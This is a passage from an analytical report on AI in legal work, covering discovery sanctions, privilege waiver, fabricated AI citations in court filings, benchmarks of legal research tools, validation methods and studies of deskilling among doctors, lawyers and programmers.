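Walgreens also wanted the court to dismiss the case, bar the insurers from recovering damages and costs, or instruct the jury to draw conclusions against them. Kendall called these sanctions "either not warranted or not available under the law." Such an instruction lets jurors assume that documents they can't see were damaging. *New Mexico Oncology and Hematology Consultants, Ltd. v. Presbyterian Healthcare Services*, a case about lost evidence, helps explain the refusal, because it describes this kind of instruction as branding a party "a bad actor" and requires proof of bad faith. In *BCBSM*, most of the missing documents had survived and Walgreens eventually received them, so it could show the damaging ones to the jury.

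### When the requesting party pays

A party can also have to pay for an opponent's review that worked. In *Lawson v. Spirit AeroSystems* (2020), the plaintiff kept asking for more after the company's TAR review had reached 85% recall, and the court ordered him to pay for the review. Ahmadia and colleagues report that the award included hundreds of thousands of dollars for 3,620.9 hours of attorney review.

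The court did this under a different power, which lets it protect a party from undue expense in discovery. The company had to prove only that the review the plaintiff insisted on was out of proportion to what the case needed, not that he had broken a rule. Few of the documents were responsive, and he kept insisting on the review after that became clear.

*Lawson* and *BCBSM* show that a requesting party must decide whether to push for further searching without knowing what it will find, and may bear much of the cost even if it is right. In *BCBSM*, Walgreens was right to keep pushing but still had to pay most of the cost of proving it. In *Lawson*, the plaintiff pushed too far and paid for both sides' efforts.

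### Privileged documents

Producing too many documents can be worse for the client than producing too few. If a privileged document goes to the other side, the client may lose the right to keep it out of the case, and money cannot fully make up for that loss.

The leading warning is *Victor Stanley v. Creative Pipe* (2008), in which Magistrate Judge Paul Grimm held that the defendants had waived privilege over 165 documents. They had screened their files with about 70 keywords and produced the files the search did not flag. They had earlier proposed an agreement that would let them take back privileged documents, but abandoned it when the court gave them more time. When the plaintiff found the documents, the defendants could not show that they had chosen their keywords well or that anyone had sampled the results to test them. Grimm ruled against them because they had no evidence that their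 screening was reasonable, and he did not hold that keyword screening is always unreasonable.

Congress enacted Rule 502 of the Federal Rules of Evidence later that year. Under Rule 502(b), an accidental disclosure in a federal case does not waive privilege if the client took reasonable steps to prevent it and acted promptly to correct it. According to the official note, using advanced software to screen for privilege may count as reasonable steps. Ordinary management of the review may also count. Bauer cites *Datel v. Microsoft* (2011), in which the court gave weight to written instructions and a tutorial for the reviewers, and *Kandel v. Brother* (2010), in which the party had staffed and trained a review team.

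These cases suggest that a party using a language model to screen for privilege would need to show what instructions it gave, what sample it tested and what it did about the errors. An order under Rule 502(d), described earlier, removes most of the risk of losing privilege because it can protect the privilege without any inquiry into how careful the party was. Requesting an order costs almost nothing, so a lawyer has no good reason to run an unfiltered review without one.

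### Malpractice and claims against vendors

A client that loses privilege or pays a sanction because of its lawyer's mistake can sue the lawyer for malpractice. The client must generally prove that the lawyer fell below the standard of a reasonably competent lawyer, that this caused a loss, and how large the loss was. Causation is often the hardest to prove, because the client has to show that the case would have gone better if the opponent had never seen a particular email.

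J-M Manufacturing, a plastic pipe maker, brought such a claim against the law firm McDermott Will & Emery in 2011. It alleged that the firm had failed to supervise the contract lawyers who reviewed its files, and that about 3,900 of the roughly 250,000 documents given to the government were privileged. That would be an error rate of about 1.6%, which many reviewers would consider good when judging responsiveness. These were only allegations, and a complaint doesn't settle the standard of care. But the same theory of failed supervision would apply to a firm that let a language model make the privilege calls and never checked a sample.

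Malpractice law offers much less protection against missed documents. They usually harm the opponent, to whom a lawyer generally owes no duty of care. The lawyer's client may even benefit if a damaging email stays in the discard set. The client has a claim only if the omission harms it, through a fee award like the one in *BCBSM* or the cost of a second review. A firm worried about lawsuits from its clients therefore has more reason to guard against producing a privileged email than against missing a responsive one.

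A vendor's mistake does not excuse its customer in court. In the case of the 47,000 unreviewed documents, the defendants had to answer to the special master for their vendor's actions. They could try to recover the cost under the contract, but a customer has to show that the vendor broke a promise, such as a commitment to apply the agreed search terms. A vendor that misspelled those terms might have broken that promise. A missed document is harder to call a breach if the contract never promised a level of recall. Software contracts also commonly cap damages or exclude indirect losses. A customer that wants a remedy for poor recall has to negotiate one, including whose coding will be the standard for measuring recall.

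### Fabricated citations

The best-known failures of generative AI in law are in court filings. A language model asked for legal authority can invent a case, with judges, a docket number and quotations. Lawyers sign these filings under Rule 11, which, like Rule 26(g), requires a reasonable inquiry.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, and kept defending the cases after the airline's lawyers said they couldn't find them. In June 2023 the judge found bad faith and fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Damien Charlotin, a French legal scholar, keeps a database of such decisions worldwide, *AI Hallucination Cases*, which lists *Mata* with ten fabrications.

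The list has grown fast. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) counted about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, some 90% of them from that year. heise online's *AI hallucinations in court* put the total above 1,300 by April 2026. The legal software company Vaquill (2026) reported 2,184 on October 10, 2026, including 1,492 in the United States, so the total had tripled in a little over nine months. A researcher at Stanford CIS, a center for internet law, found that her sample was out of date almost immediately.

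These totals are a poor measure of how lawyers in general behave. Charlotin includes people who represent themselves, and they account for 30 of the 50 most recent decisions in a copy of the list from the end of May 2026. Only five of the 50 show a monetary penalty, two of them against lawyers, though courts had not yet decided whether to sanction some of the other lawyers.

Penalties vary widely. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000. In May 2026, an Oklahoma court imposed $22,749 in penalties in a divorce case, referred the lawyer to the bar and required an audit of the firm's knowledge base. The same month, a federal court in Alabama removed a lawyer from a case over four false quotations and barred the lawyer from appearing there for six months.

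Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a heavier sanction. A federal judge in New York imposed case-terminating sanctions over false citations, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered them. Ending a case also harms the client, who may not have known how the lawyer wrote the brief.

A lawyer who signs a filing isn't always penalized for its errors, either. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in a Delaware case found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but fined only two of them $3,000. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

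### Conduct rules and California's new law

Professional discipline is separate from sanctions in a case. Regulators can reprimand, suspend or disbar a lawyer without showing that a client lost money. In May 2026, Oklahoma's Supreme Court publicly reprimanded a lawyer who had used ChatGPT and cited four fabricated cases.

The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512*, issued in July 2024, applies the existing conduct rules to generative AI. Lawyers must understand a tool's limits, protect confidential information, supervise the people who use the tool and charge reasonable fees. How much of the output they must check depends on the tool and the task. This is sensible, since a first draft of an email needs less checking than a privilege screen, but the opinion gives no number or method for checking. It is advisory, and each state enforces its own rules.

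California has gone further with Senate Bill 574, which the governor signed on September 30, 2026, and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Arnold & Porter's *California's New AI Law* (2026) explains that a responsible attorney must have "personally verified" every citation in a court filing, whatever its source. Law firms normally share responsibility for violations by their lawyers and employees. Courts have yet to decide what personal verification involves, but the court in *Noland* said the attorney must read the authority and confirm that it exists.

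The law also sets four general duties for lawyers who use generative AI. They may not delegate the practice of law to it, or enter confidential information into it unless access is limited to people bound to protect that information. They must take reasonable steps to verify its output and correct errors, and they must disclose its use to the court for documents they submit. The duty to verify applies to AI output generally, so it seems to cover document review. The law has no provision making the firm jointly responsible for these duties, as it does for the citation rule.

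The "personally verified" standard suits a brief because a lawyer can read the thirty cases in it. "Reasonable steps" suits document review, where personally verifying a model's decisions on 200,000 documents would mean doing the whole review again. The lawyer has to rely on a sample, and the statute doesn't define how large or how accurate that sample must be.

### What gets punished

An opponent can expose a fabricated case by looking it up, which takes a few minutes and costs almost nothing. If no court ever issued the decision, the lawyer can't call a competing expert or argue over a statistical margin. In *BCBSM*, by contrast, it took two and a half years to get from the first claim that production was complete to the end of the repair, and Walgreens alone spent about $3.3 million on the special master process, vendors and experts. The dispute got that far because some of the insurers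 had already produced documents in another lawsuit, the CVS case. Without those documents, Walgreens might have had only a small production and a suspicion, which was not enough for the plaintiffs in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*.

The same pattern appears among errors in briefs. Describing a real case wrongly can mislead a judge as much as inventing one, but someone has to read the decision to notice the error. Of the 50 decisions from May 2026, 42 involved something fabricated and only one rested on misrepresentation alone. This imbalance is partly because the database exists to collect AI inventions. Judges may also be more forgiving of a misreading. Mealey's *Federal Judge Declines To Impose Sanctions Against Attorney In Coverage Dispute* (2026) reports that a Michigan judge declined to sanction a lawyer who had apparently misrepresented several holdings, possibly through AI, after the lawyer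 took corrective action.

Fabrication arguably deserves harsher treatment, because a citation to a case that doesn't exist is always a false statement to the court, whereas the rules expect even a reasonable search to miss documents. Fabrications can also do serious damage. In *H. C. v. Contreras*, a California case on Charlotin's list, both a lawyer and the judge had apparently relied on AI-generated material, and an appeals court reversed the judgment. Even research tools built for lawyers had error rates of 17% to 33% in a 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

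Few failed reviews lead to sanctions because courts can punish only the failures that someone finds, not because of the difference in culpability. When the other side catches an invented case, the error has wasted time and embarrassed the lawyer, but often hasn't yet affected a ruling. If a relevant email stays in the discard set, its absence can change the result of a trial without anyone knowing the email existed.

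Sanctions are a poor measure of where AI-assisted legal work does the most harm. They also give lawyers more reason to check citations than to check document review. A lawyer with one spare hour before a deadline can check the citations in a brief and avoid a public reprimand, or read a sample of the documents discarded in review and perhaps discover a problem that the opponent could never have proved.

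## Can AI legal research and drafting be validated in the same way?

Document review is easy to test for five reasons. Each document is either responsive or not. The collection is fixed once someone has gathered the files. Reviewers handle its thousands of documents in the same way, so a random sample is representative of the rest. Some mistakes are acceptable because a party only has to make a reasonable search. And an expert can code a document quickly without seeing what the software decided. That independence is essential because, as Grossman (2024) argues, a recall estimate means little if the judgments behind it also helped to train the software or decide when to stop the review.

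Lawyers now use generative AI for other work too, and none of it meets all five conditions.

| Work | Yes-or-no question? | Fixed material? | Many similar items? | Tolerates some error? | Can an expert judge a sample? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research memo | Seldom | No, any law might apply | No | Little, since one missed case can reverse the advice | Only by redoing the research |
| Summary of testimony | No | Yes, the transcript | Only in large cases | Some | Yes, by reading the transcript |
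| Chronology | For each date | Yes, once someone picks the documents | Yes, the entries | Some | Yes for entries, but not for missing events |
| New contract | No | No | No, the clauses affect one another | Little | Yes, but experts differ |
| Brief | For each citation | No | Only the citations | None for invented cases | Yes, but experts differ |

Whether AI work can be validated in the same way depends more on the task than on the type of document. A firm that uses AI to check whether each of 5,000 existing leases allows subletting could test the results just as it tests a document review, because the answers are yes or no and the collection is fixed. But if the firm uses AI to draft a new lease, it has no list of correct answers to compare the draft with.

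Researchers can test legal research tools on many varied tasks, as Grossman, Cormack and Baron wanted for document review. But in their National Law Review article, they also called for a blind sample in each case where someone uses the tool. Blind sampling is much harder for legal research because a memo is a single piece of work, and a random tenth of its sentences may not include the one that decides the question.

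### Errors that a lookup can settle

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, sort the citation errors in court filings into five types:

- The case does not exist.
- The name belongs to one case and the citation to another.
- The page number is wrong.
- The quotation differs from the original.
- The case is real but does not support the point.

Anyone with a good legal database can settle the first four almost mechanically. The fifth usually requires someone to read and understand the decision. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, found many errors of this fifth kind in research tools sold to lawyers. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research stated the opposite of what the US Supreme Court had held about collateral for fraudulent loans. In another answer, it attributed a policy to a court when the defendant had announced it. It also claimed that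 Nebraska's highest court had reversed the US Supreme Court on federal law, which no state court can do.

This example shows how the checks work together. Police in California stop a driver, search her car for her license and find drugs. Her lawyer asks an AI tool whether the search was lawful, and the tool writes a short memo concluding that it was. The memo and *People v. Quillmark* are invented, but Magesh and colleagues found the error about *Lopez* in a real answer from Lexis+ AI.

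| What the memo does | What is wrong | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Cites *People v. Quillmark* | There is no such case | Looking up the citation |
| Quotes *People v. Lopez* | One word differs from the opinion | Searching the opinion's text |
| Gives a page for the quotation | The passage is three pages later | Opening that page |
| Relies on the rule in *Arturo D.*, citing *Lopez* in support | *Lopez* overruled *Arturo D.* | Reading *Lopez* |
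| States that the client "refused" to show her license | She told the police she had left it at home | Reading the police report and seeing why the difference matters |
| Omits the rule that prosecutors may use evidence the police would have found anyway | The rule could decide the case even if the search was unlawful | Knowing the law, or researching it again |

Correcting only the first three errors would improve the memo's citations but leave its conclusion wrong. A citator, a service that flags overruled cases, could catch the fourth error, but only if the lawyer looks up *Arturo D.* as well as *Lopez*, which is still good law. California will require lawyers to personally check every citation in court filings, and that check should also catch the fourth error if the lawyer reads *Lopez* properly. The check would not catch the last two errors, because neither involves a citation.

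The tool also sometimes leaves out the citation that would expose a mistake. Magesh and colleagues found several answers in which Westlaw's tool stated a rule from an overruled case without naming the case. They suspect the software was suppressing citations to flagged decisions.

Software can do some of this checking. Liu and colleagues tested five models on 1,300 excerpts, most of them from real briefs in which they had planted errors. GPT-5, with access to legal search tools, found 84% of the errors, including 95% of the altered quotations, 83% of the misrepresented cases and 53% of the wrong page numbers. Its F1 score of 55% implies precision of about 41%, so roughly three in five of its warnings were false. The result for misrepresented cases is encouraging, though planted errors may be easier to spot than an AI's own misreading. The test did not cover authorities that a brief should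 have cited but didn't.

### What tests of research tools have found

The error rates of 17% to 33% that lawyers often quote for legal research tools come from Magesh and colleagues, who tested three commercial products and GPT-4 in the spring of 2024. They compiled 202 questions and registered them before the test, so that they couldn't choose questions the tools were known to get wrong. Some came from bar exam preparation, others concerned disagreements between courts or recent changes in the law, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers read every answer and called it a hallucination if it was false or if its sources didn't support it.

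Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on about 17%. Westlaw's tool answered 42% accurately and hallucinated on 33%. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but on more than 60% of the questions it either gave no real answer or cited no sources. The products had changed by the time the study appeared in a journal in 2025, so its results describe older versions. The study also counted partly correct answers as correct, so its error rates leave out most omissions.

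Fabrication has not fallen steadily with newer models. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting prompts to eight versions of ChatGPT and checked over 8,000 citations. The share with a nonexistent case or the wrong name fell from about 25% for early versions to 1.2% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer versions also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which makes checking slower. Models may be less reliable at citing cases than statutes. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a human check of essays by older models found that 67% of references to precedents were false, compared with 15% of references to laws.

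In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) measured recall and precision by turning legal research into a yes-or-no task. They asked 1,647 questions about whether a particular state's unemployment insurance law contained a particular rule. The answer key was a survey that takes attorneys at the US Department of Labor over six months to compile.

| Tool | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
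|---|---|---|---|
| Answering yes every time | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% | 50% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% | 69% |
| STARA | 83% | 87% | 76% |

Some of the same researchers had helped develop STARA, a university research tool. It takes hours to survey fifty states, while the commercial tools are advertised as taking minutes. Westlaw's tool was at a disadvantage because it accepts only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the context. Of 24 answers from Lexis+ AI, 12 changed when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty.

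The researchers then examined the 181 rules that STARA had apparently reported by mistake. They found that 135 were correct and the government attorneys had missed them. Correcting the answer key raised STARA's accuracy to 92%, but nobody made the same correction to the commercial tools' scores, so 83% is the fairer figure for comparison.

The most demanding recent test is *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which gave thirteen models 413 questions written by practicing attorneys. The models could search the web and a case-law database for up to three hours. An answer passed only if its citations checked out and it met every requirement on the attorneys' list, which had about nine on average. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, gave passing answers to 42.9% of the questions, although it earned 85% of the available partial credit. Without the search tools, that fell to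 8.7%.

Across all the models, about 30% of answers missed a requirement that the attorneys had marked as central. The pass rate was 20% on questions that involved reconciling several authorities, some of them in conflict, and 30% on the other questions.

One sample question concerns a Virginia trucking company that wants to stop paying for leased refrigerated trailers that have broken down. Claude Opus 4.8 gave eight valid citations but missed one of the twelve requirements. Kimi K2.6 met all twelve but cited no authority. Grok 4.3 never used the case-law database and earned 76% of the credit. All three answers failed, but a lawyer would have to fix each one differently.

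The thirteen models all came out between February and June 2026, so newer ones may do better. Unlike the early TAR studies, the benchmark includes no score for people doing the same work under the same rules, though the gaps in the Labor Department's survey suggest that attorneys would not get a perfect score either.

### Cameron's line between classification and interpretation

Neil Cameron, who criticized the Redgrave study's validation, argues that the methods developed for TAR can test classification but not interpretation. In March 2026, Andrew Peck played the judge in a mock hearing at a legal technology conference and ruled that recall and precision were enough to justify a generative AI review. Cameron (2026) objected in *Legalweek’s GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded* that these figures measure only whether the right documents ended up in the production, not whether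 the AI's summaries were faithful, its reasons for withholding privileged documents were correct, or it drew the lawyers' attention to the right witnesses.

He proposed a rule for each use. Parties can keep using the existing tests for tools that work within established TAR methods. Lawyers' ordinary conduct rules cover the use of AI for research, argument and strategy. If generative AI decides which documents to produce or withhold, the party must follow the TAR process, read every document, or prove that the tool is at least as accurate and reliable as TAR was required to be. Legal IT Insider's *From TAR to HAR report* (2026), which he wrote, proposes a separate framework for what he calls human AI-assisted review. He has also announced a longer article in the Federal Courts Law Review.

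According to Morgan Lewis' *Ground Truth* (2026), many practitioners already draw a similar line by applying TAR tests to document review and professional responsibility standards to interpretive work. But those standards require lawyers to check AI output without giving them a method, so this division leaves them without a test for AI research.

Citations do not fill the gap. Cameron credits Maura Grossman with the point that a citation shows that the software consulted the right document, not that it interpreted the document correctly. eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations are Different for eDiscovery Solutions* (2026) fairly replies that links at least let a reader check a statement against the evidence. Someone still has to read the document, though, which takes up some of the time the AI saved.

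Cameron is right that a good recall figure doesn't validate a summary. His distinction between classification and interpretation is less convincing, because classification can require a lot of interpretation. Deciding whether an email shows reckless disregard of drug marketing rules, as in the Redgrave study, takes legal judgment. Researchers could still test those decisions because an expert could answer yes or no for each document. Afane and colleagues made part of legal research testable in the same way. Extending this approach to other legal work depends on how much of that work people can turn into questions an expert can mark.

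### Splitting the work into claims

Cameron doubts that a chronology can be properly tested, because it has no yes-or-no answer key. One possible solution is to break the text into separate claims and mark each one. According to *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), lawyers already work much like this when they split an answer into assertions, check each one, and then look for critical omissions.

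Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, scored answers about EU data protection law and Luxembourg's civil law claim by claim. In the best system's answers on data protection, only 1.5% of claims lacked support, but 20% of answers contained at least one such claim. These answers contained about 18 claims on average. If each claim had an independent 1.5% chance of being unsupported, about 24% of answers (1 − 0.985¹⁸) would contain at least one, which is close to the observed 20%. An unsupported claim may still be true, but a vendor could advertise a 1.5% error rate for a product that gives lawyers a problem to find in one of every five answers.

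Marking so many claims by hand is slow, so researchers often give the job to another language model. In Legal Research Bench, GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of three attorneys on 87% of 341 requirements, while the attorneys agreed with one another on 83%. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because a majority is a steadier standard than one colleague, but the automated marking was clearly usable. GPT-5.4 had the advantage of marking against a detailed list of requirements written by attorneys. Automated marking did worse in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), which tested older models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. The models scored up to 88% on the knowledge questions, but none passed the written judgment, and an AI grader's marks differed substantially from the human examiners'.

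Checking a text claim by claim shows whether its contents are right, but not what it leaves out. Omissions can be partly checked when the source is fixed. *Long-Context Long-Form Question Answering for Legal Domain* (2026) has a model list the claims in the source that a complete answer needs, then check that each one appears in the answer. This could work for a summary of testimony, because anything missing from the summary must be in the transcript. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) takes the more modest approach of pointing out possible omissions to a human checker. Even with a fixed source, someone has to know what matters, because a witness's remark about rain may look trivial to anyone who hasn't read the accident report.

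For a research memo, the equivalent of the discard set is every authority the memo does not cite. If five important cases lie among a million uncited decisions, a random sample of 2,400 has only about a 1% chance of containing any of them, so an elusion test is useless here. Careful editing doesn't solve the problem either. Grey, who works for the legal software company iManage, points out in *Legal artificial intelligence is creating a hidden writing problem* that editors can't catch a gap they don't know to look for.

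A second, independent search is a better check. Afane and colleagues found the 135 rules missing from the Labor Department's survey by comparing it with STARA's results and reading the statutes where the two differed. A lawyer could likewise compare the authorities in an AI memo with those found by a colleague or a different tool. This comparison won't reveal anything both searches missed, and two tools built on the same model may well miss the same things.

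Scoring against a list of requirements can also catch omissions, but only those that the list's writers thought of. Fifteen attorneys, with an average of 15 years' experience, spent about four hours on each item in Legal Research Bench, or about 1,650 hours in total. That effort is reasonable for a benchmark that many firms can use, but nobody has such a list for a client's new question, and writing one means doing the research. The attorneys also kept only questions with an objective answer, which excluded strategy, negotiation and most drafting choices. For that kind of work, experts can pick the better of two drafts without writing criteria first, although the better draft may still be bad. *JudgmentBench* (2026) collected both scores against criteria and comparisons on the same legal work.

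A law firm can also check a random sample of its AI memos. Suppose an expert repeats the research for 20 of them without seeing the AI's answers. At four hours each, this takes 80 hours. If the expert finds no serious errors in the 20 memos, the firm can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 14% of its AI memos contain one. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the expert would need to check about 300 memos, which would take 1,200 hours, and find no serious errors.

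Even that result would be an average over past work. In document review, the sample comes from the same collection as the production it tests, and a party that gets a bad result can fix that production before the case ends. A sample of last year's memos can help a firm decide which tool to buy or how closely to check its output, but a lawyer can't use it to tell whether the memo about the car search is right.

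## Do lawyers lose the ability to check work they no longer do?

Sampling a review only works if the lawyer who codes the sample can tell when the software is wrong. If that lawyer's judgment gets worse, the review may appear to improve. Suppose a sample contains 100 responsive documents, and the software found 80 and missed 20 that are hard to recognize. A lawyer who recognizes all 100 will estimate recall at 80%. A lawyer who overlooks half of the hard ones will count only 90 responsive documents and estimate recall at 80/90, or 89%.

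### Who reads the documents

| Method | What first-pass reviewers read | What a senior lawyer reads |
|---|---|---|
| Linear review | Everything left after keyword and date filters | A portion of the coded documents, to correct mistakes |
| TAR 1.0 | Usually the documents above the cut-off | The control and training sets, typically 800 to 4,000 documents |
| CAL | The highest-ranked documents, until the review stops | Samples, for quality checks |
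| Generative AI | The documents the model marks responsive, or nothing | Small samples while writing the prompt, then about 1,000 documents to test it |

First-pass reviewers read much less than they used to. Senior lawyers never read everything, and their share of the reading has risen and fallen. With TAR 1.0, they read more documents themselves than before, because the software learned from their decisions. They read less with CAL, which learns from the ordinary coding of contract reviewers. With generative AI, senior lawyers do some of that reading again, since someone who knows the case has to write the prompt and code the test sample.

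The larger change is at the bottom. In Redgrave's comparison, the managed review used 24 first-pass reviewers and the aiR review used none.

### Bainbridge and the three losses

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation, but operators now get less practice.

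Bainbridge made three points about what operators lose. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who only monitors may become an inexperienced one. The first people to supervise an automated plant had learned by running it by hand, and the next generation would not have that experience. Operators also need to know the plant's current state, and those who controlled plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

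Each point has a counterpart in legal work.

| Loss | Example | What would test it | Measured in law so far | Kind of remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A skill fades | A senior lawyer who relies on AI for years starts to overlook subtle documents | Testing experienced lawyers without AI, before and after they use it | No known study | Practice |
| A skill never develops | A junior who has only reviewed AI drafts can't recognize a weak one | Training beginners with and without AI, then testing them all without it years later | One trial, lasting about three hours | Training |
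| Knowledge of the case is missing | A skilled lawyer doesn't know that engineers called a device the "air truck" | Questioning lawyers about the documents in their own cases | No known study | Reading more of this case's documents |

The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses "deskilling" for losing a skill and "never-skilling" for not acquiring it in the first place. A study of one is little evidence about the other, because testing lawyers with thirty years' experience can't show whether beginners will learn. Neither group can get to know a new client's files by practicing on old ones.

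### Do experienced people get worse?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. After that, the appointment date determined whether the doctor had the software's help. The study compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the change with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

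Before the software was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterward, when working without it, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The difference was six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was not a randomized test of deskilling, and other changes could have affected the results. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients they examined with AI, a lower rate than before they had it. The figures fit two explanations. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, although the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Or, as Budzyń and colleagues suspect, doctors who had grown used to the software may have done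 worse without it, which would make AI look more helpful in trials than it is.

Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, focused and responsible when working without AI. In three months, doctors are more likely to get used to a machine pointing out adenomas than to forget how to recognize them.

A larger study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimeters in 28.3% of patients at the start and 27.2% at the end. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

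That is a fall of about 7% in the odds, with an interval from a 24% fall to a 12% rise, compared with an estimated 31% fall in the Polish study. The Norwegian result is therefore consistent with a small loss, but a loss as large as Poland's is unlikely for these doctors. They may have relied on the software less, though, since it had not improved their results even while they were using it. The two studies also counted different kinds of growth, and neither randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI for a period.

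*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, identified direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one. A 2010 aviation study by Ebbatson and colleagues offers some further support. It found that how well airline pilots flew by hand depended more on how much they had done so recently than on their total career hours. Flying an aircraft is a different kind of skill from judging an email, but the result is a reason not to assume that long experience preserves a skill without recent practice.

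No one appears to have run a comparable test on senior lawyers. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota who has run several trials of AI in legal work, predicts, without data, that they will lose less skill than juniors because their skills are already well established. This is plausible for document review, because senior lawyers rarely did the first reading and still read the important documents before questioning a witness or going to trial. They risk losing more skill if they stop researching and drafting.

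### Do juniors still learn?

*Who Learns to Think Like a Lawyer?* (2026) makes the clearest argument that lawyers won't be able to check work they no longer do. Stevie Cline, who has been the chief lawyer at four technology companies, argues that reviewing a document requires the expertise that drafting was supposed to develop. An experienced lawyer notices that a memo has misread a case because she once made that mistake and someone corrected her, but a junior who starts out as a reviewer has no such experience. Cline adds that searching for cases by hand builds a mental map of how they relate, while using a tool that returns three cases and a summary does not. She even calls a competent AI draft worse for learning than no draft at all. Her paper contains no new data.

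Law firm leaders have similar worries. According to Legal Cheek's *Junior lawyer development at risk as AI takes over volume work*, the consultancy Positive Group and its partners interviewed 16 leaders at large commercial firms in 2026. The leaders said juniors had traditionally developed judgment through document review, due diligence and research. One warned that there is now "less requirement to go and interrogate sources." These are the opinions of people who succeeded under the old system, and their firms had not measured whether juniors were learning less.

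Most trials in law measured only the work people did with AI. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz randomly assigned law students to work with or without GPT-4. GPT-4 made students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently, and the weakest students gained the most. Newer tools did better, improving quality on four of six assignments in a trial with 127 students described in LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025). *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that people checked debt collection cases faster and more accurately with AI. None of these results shows how well participants could work without AI after using it. Cline points out that if AI helps the weakest most, a firm may not notice that a junior hasn't learned.

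Schwarcz and three Minnesota colleagues tried to measure this in a trial published in April 2026. They expected AI to do harm. About 100 second- and third-year law students took part, and Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who had commented on a draft of the study, quotes the details:

1. Students had up to 75 minutes to read five sources on an obscure area of property law and write a memo explaining the rule. Half used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.
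2. Everyone answered six multiple-choice questions in ten minutes, without AI or the sources.
3. Everyone had up to an hour to apply the rule to a client's problem, without AI but with their own first memo.
4. Everyone spent 20 minutes revising the second memo with AI.

The students who had AI in the first step wrote memos that were 50% to 70% better, according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*. They understood the law no worse in the second step, and they did better in the third, when nobody had AI. In American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz says their advantage in the third step disappeared after the researchers accounted for the quality of the first memo. He concludes that AI had helped these students understand the rules.

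A simpler explanation is that the AI group also had better notes. A student who took an AI-assisted memo into the third step still had some of the AI's help. The closed-book questions are the cleaner test, and on those the researchers found only that AI did no harm. They had also told the AI group to read the sources, check the output and ask follow-up questions, which a hurried junior may not do. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports the researchers' conclusion that AI in itself neither harms nor promotes independent reasoning.

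The trial is good evidence that using AI carefully for an hour doesn't stop someone from understanding a new area of law that same afternoon. Schwarcz considers the effects over years the biggest risk, and says the trial can't show what they are. He still bans AI in his first-year classes.

Results from programming are less reassuring. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz and did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

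The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and fixed them on their own. They had not planned this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. But people need to be able to find errors to supervise AI, and if Cline is right, lawyers would show the same pattern.

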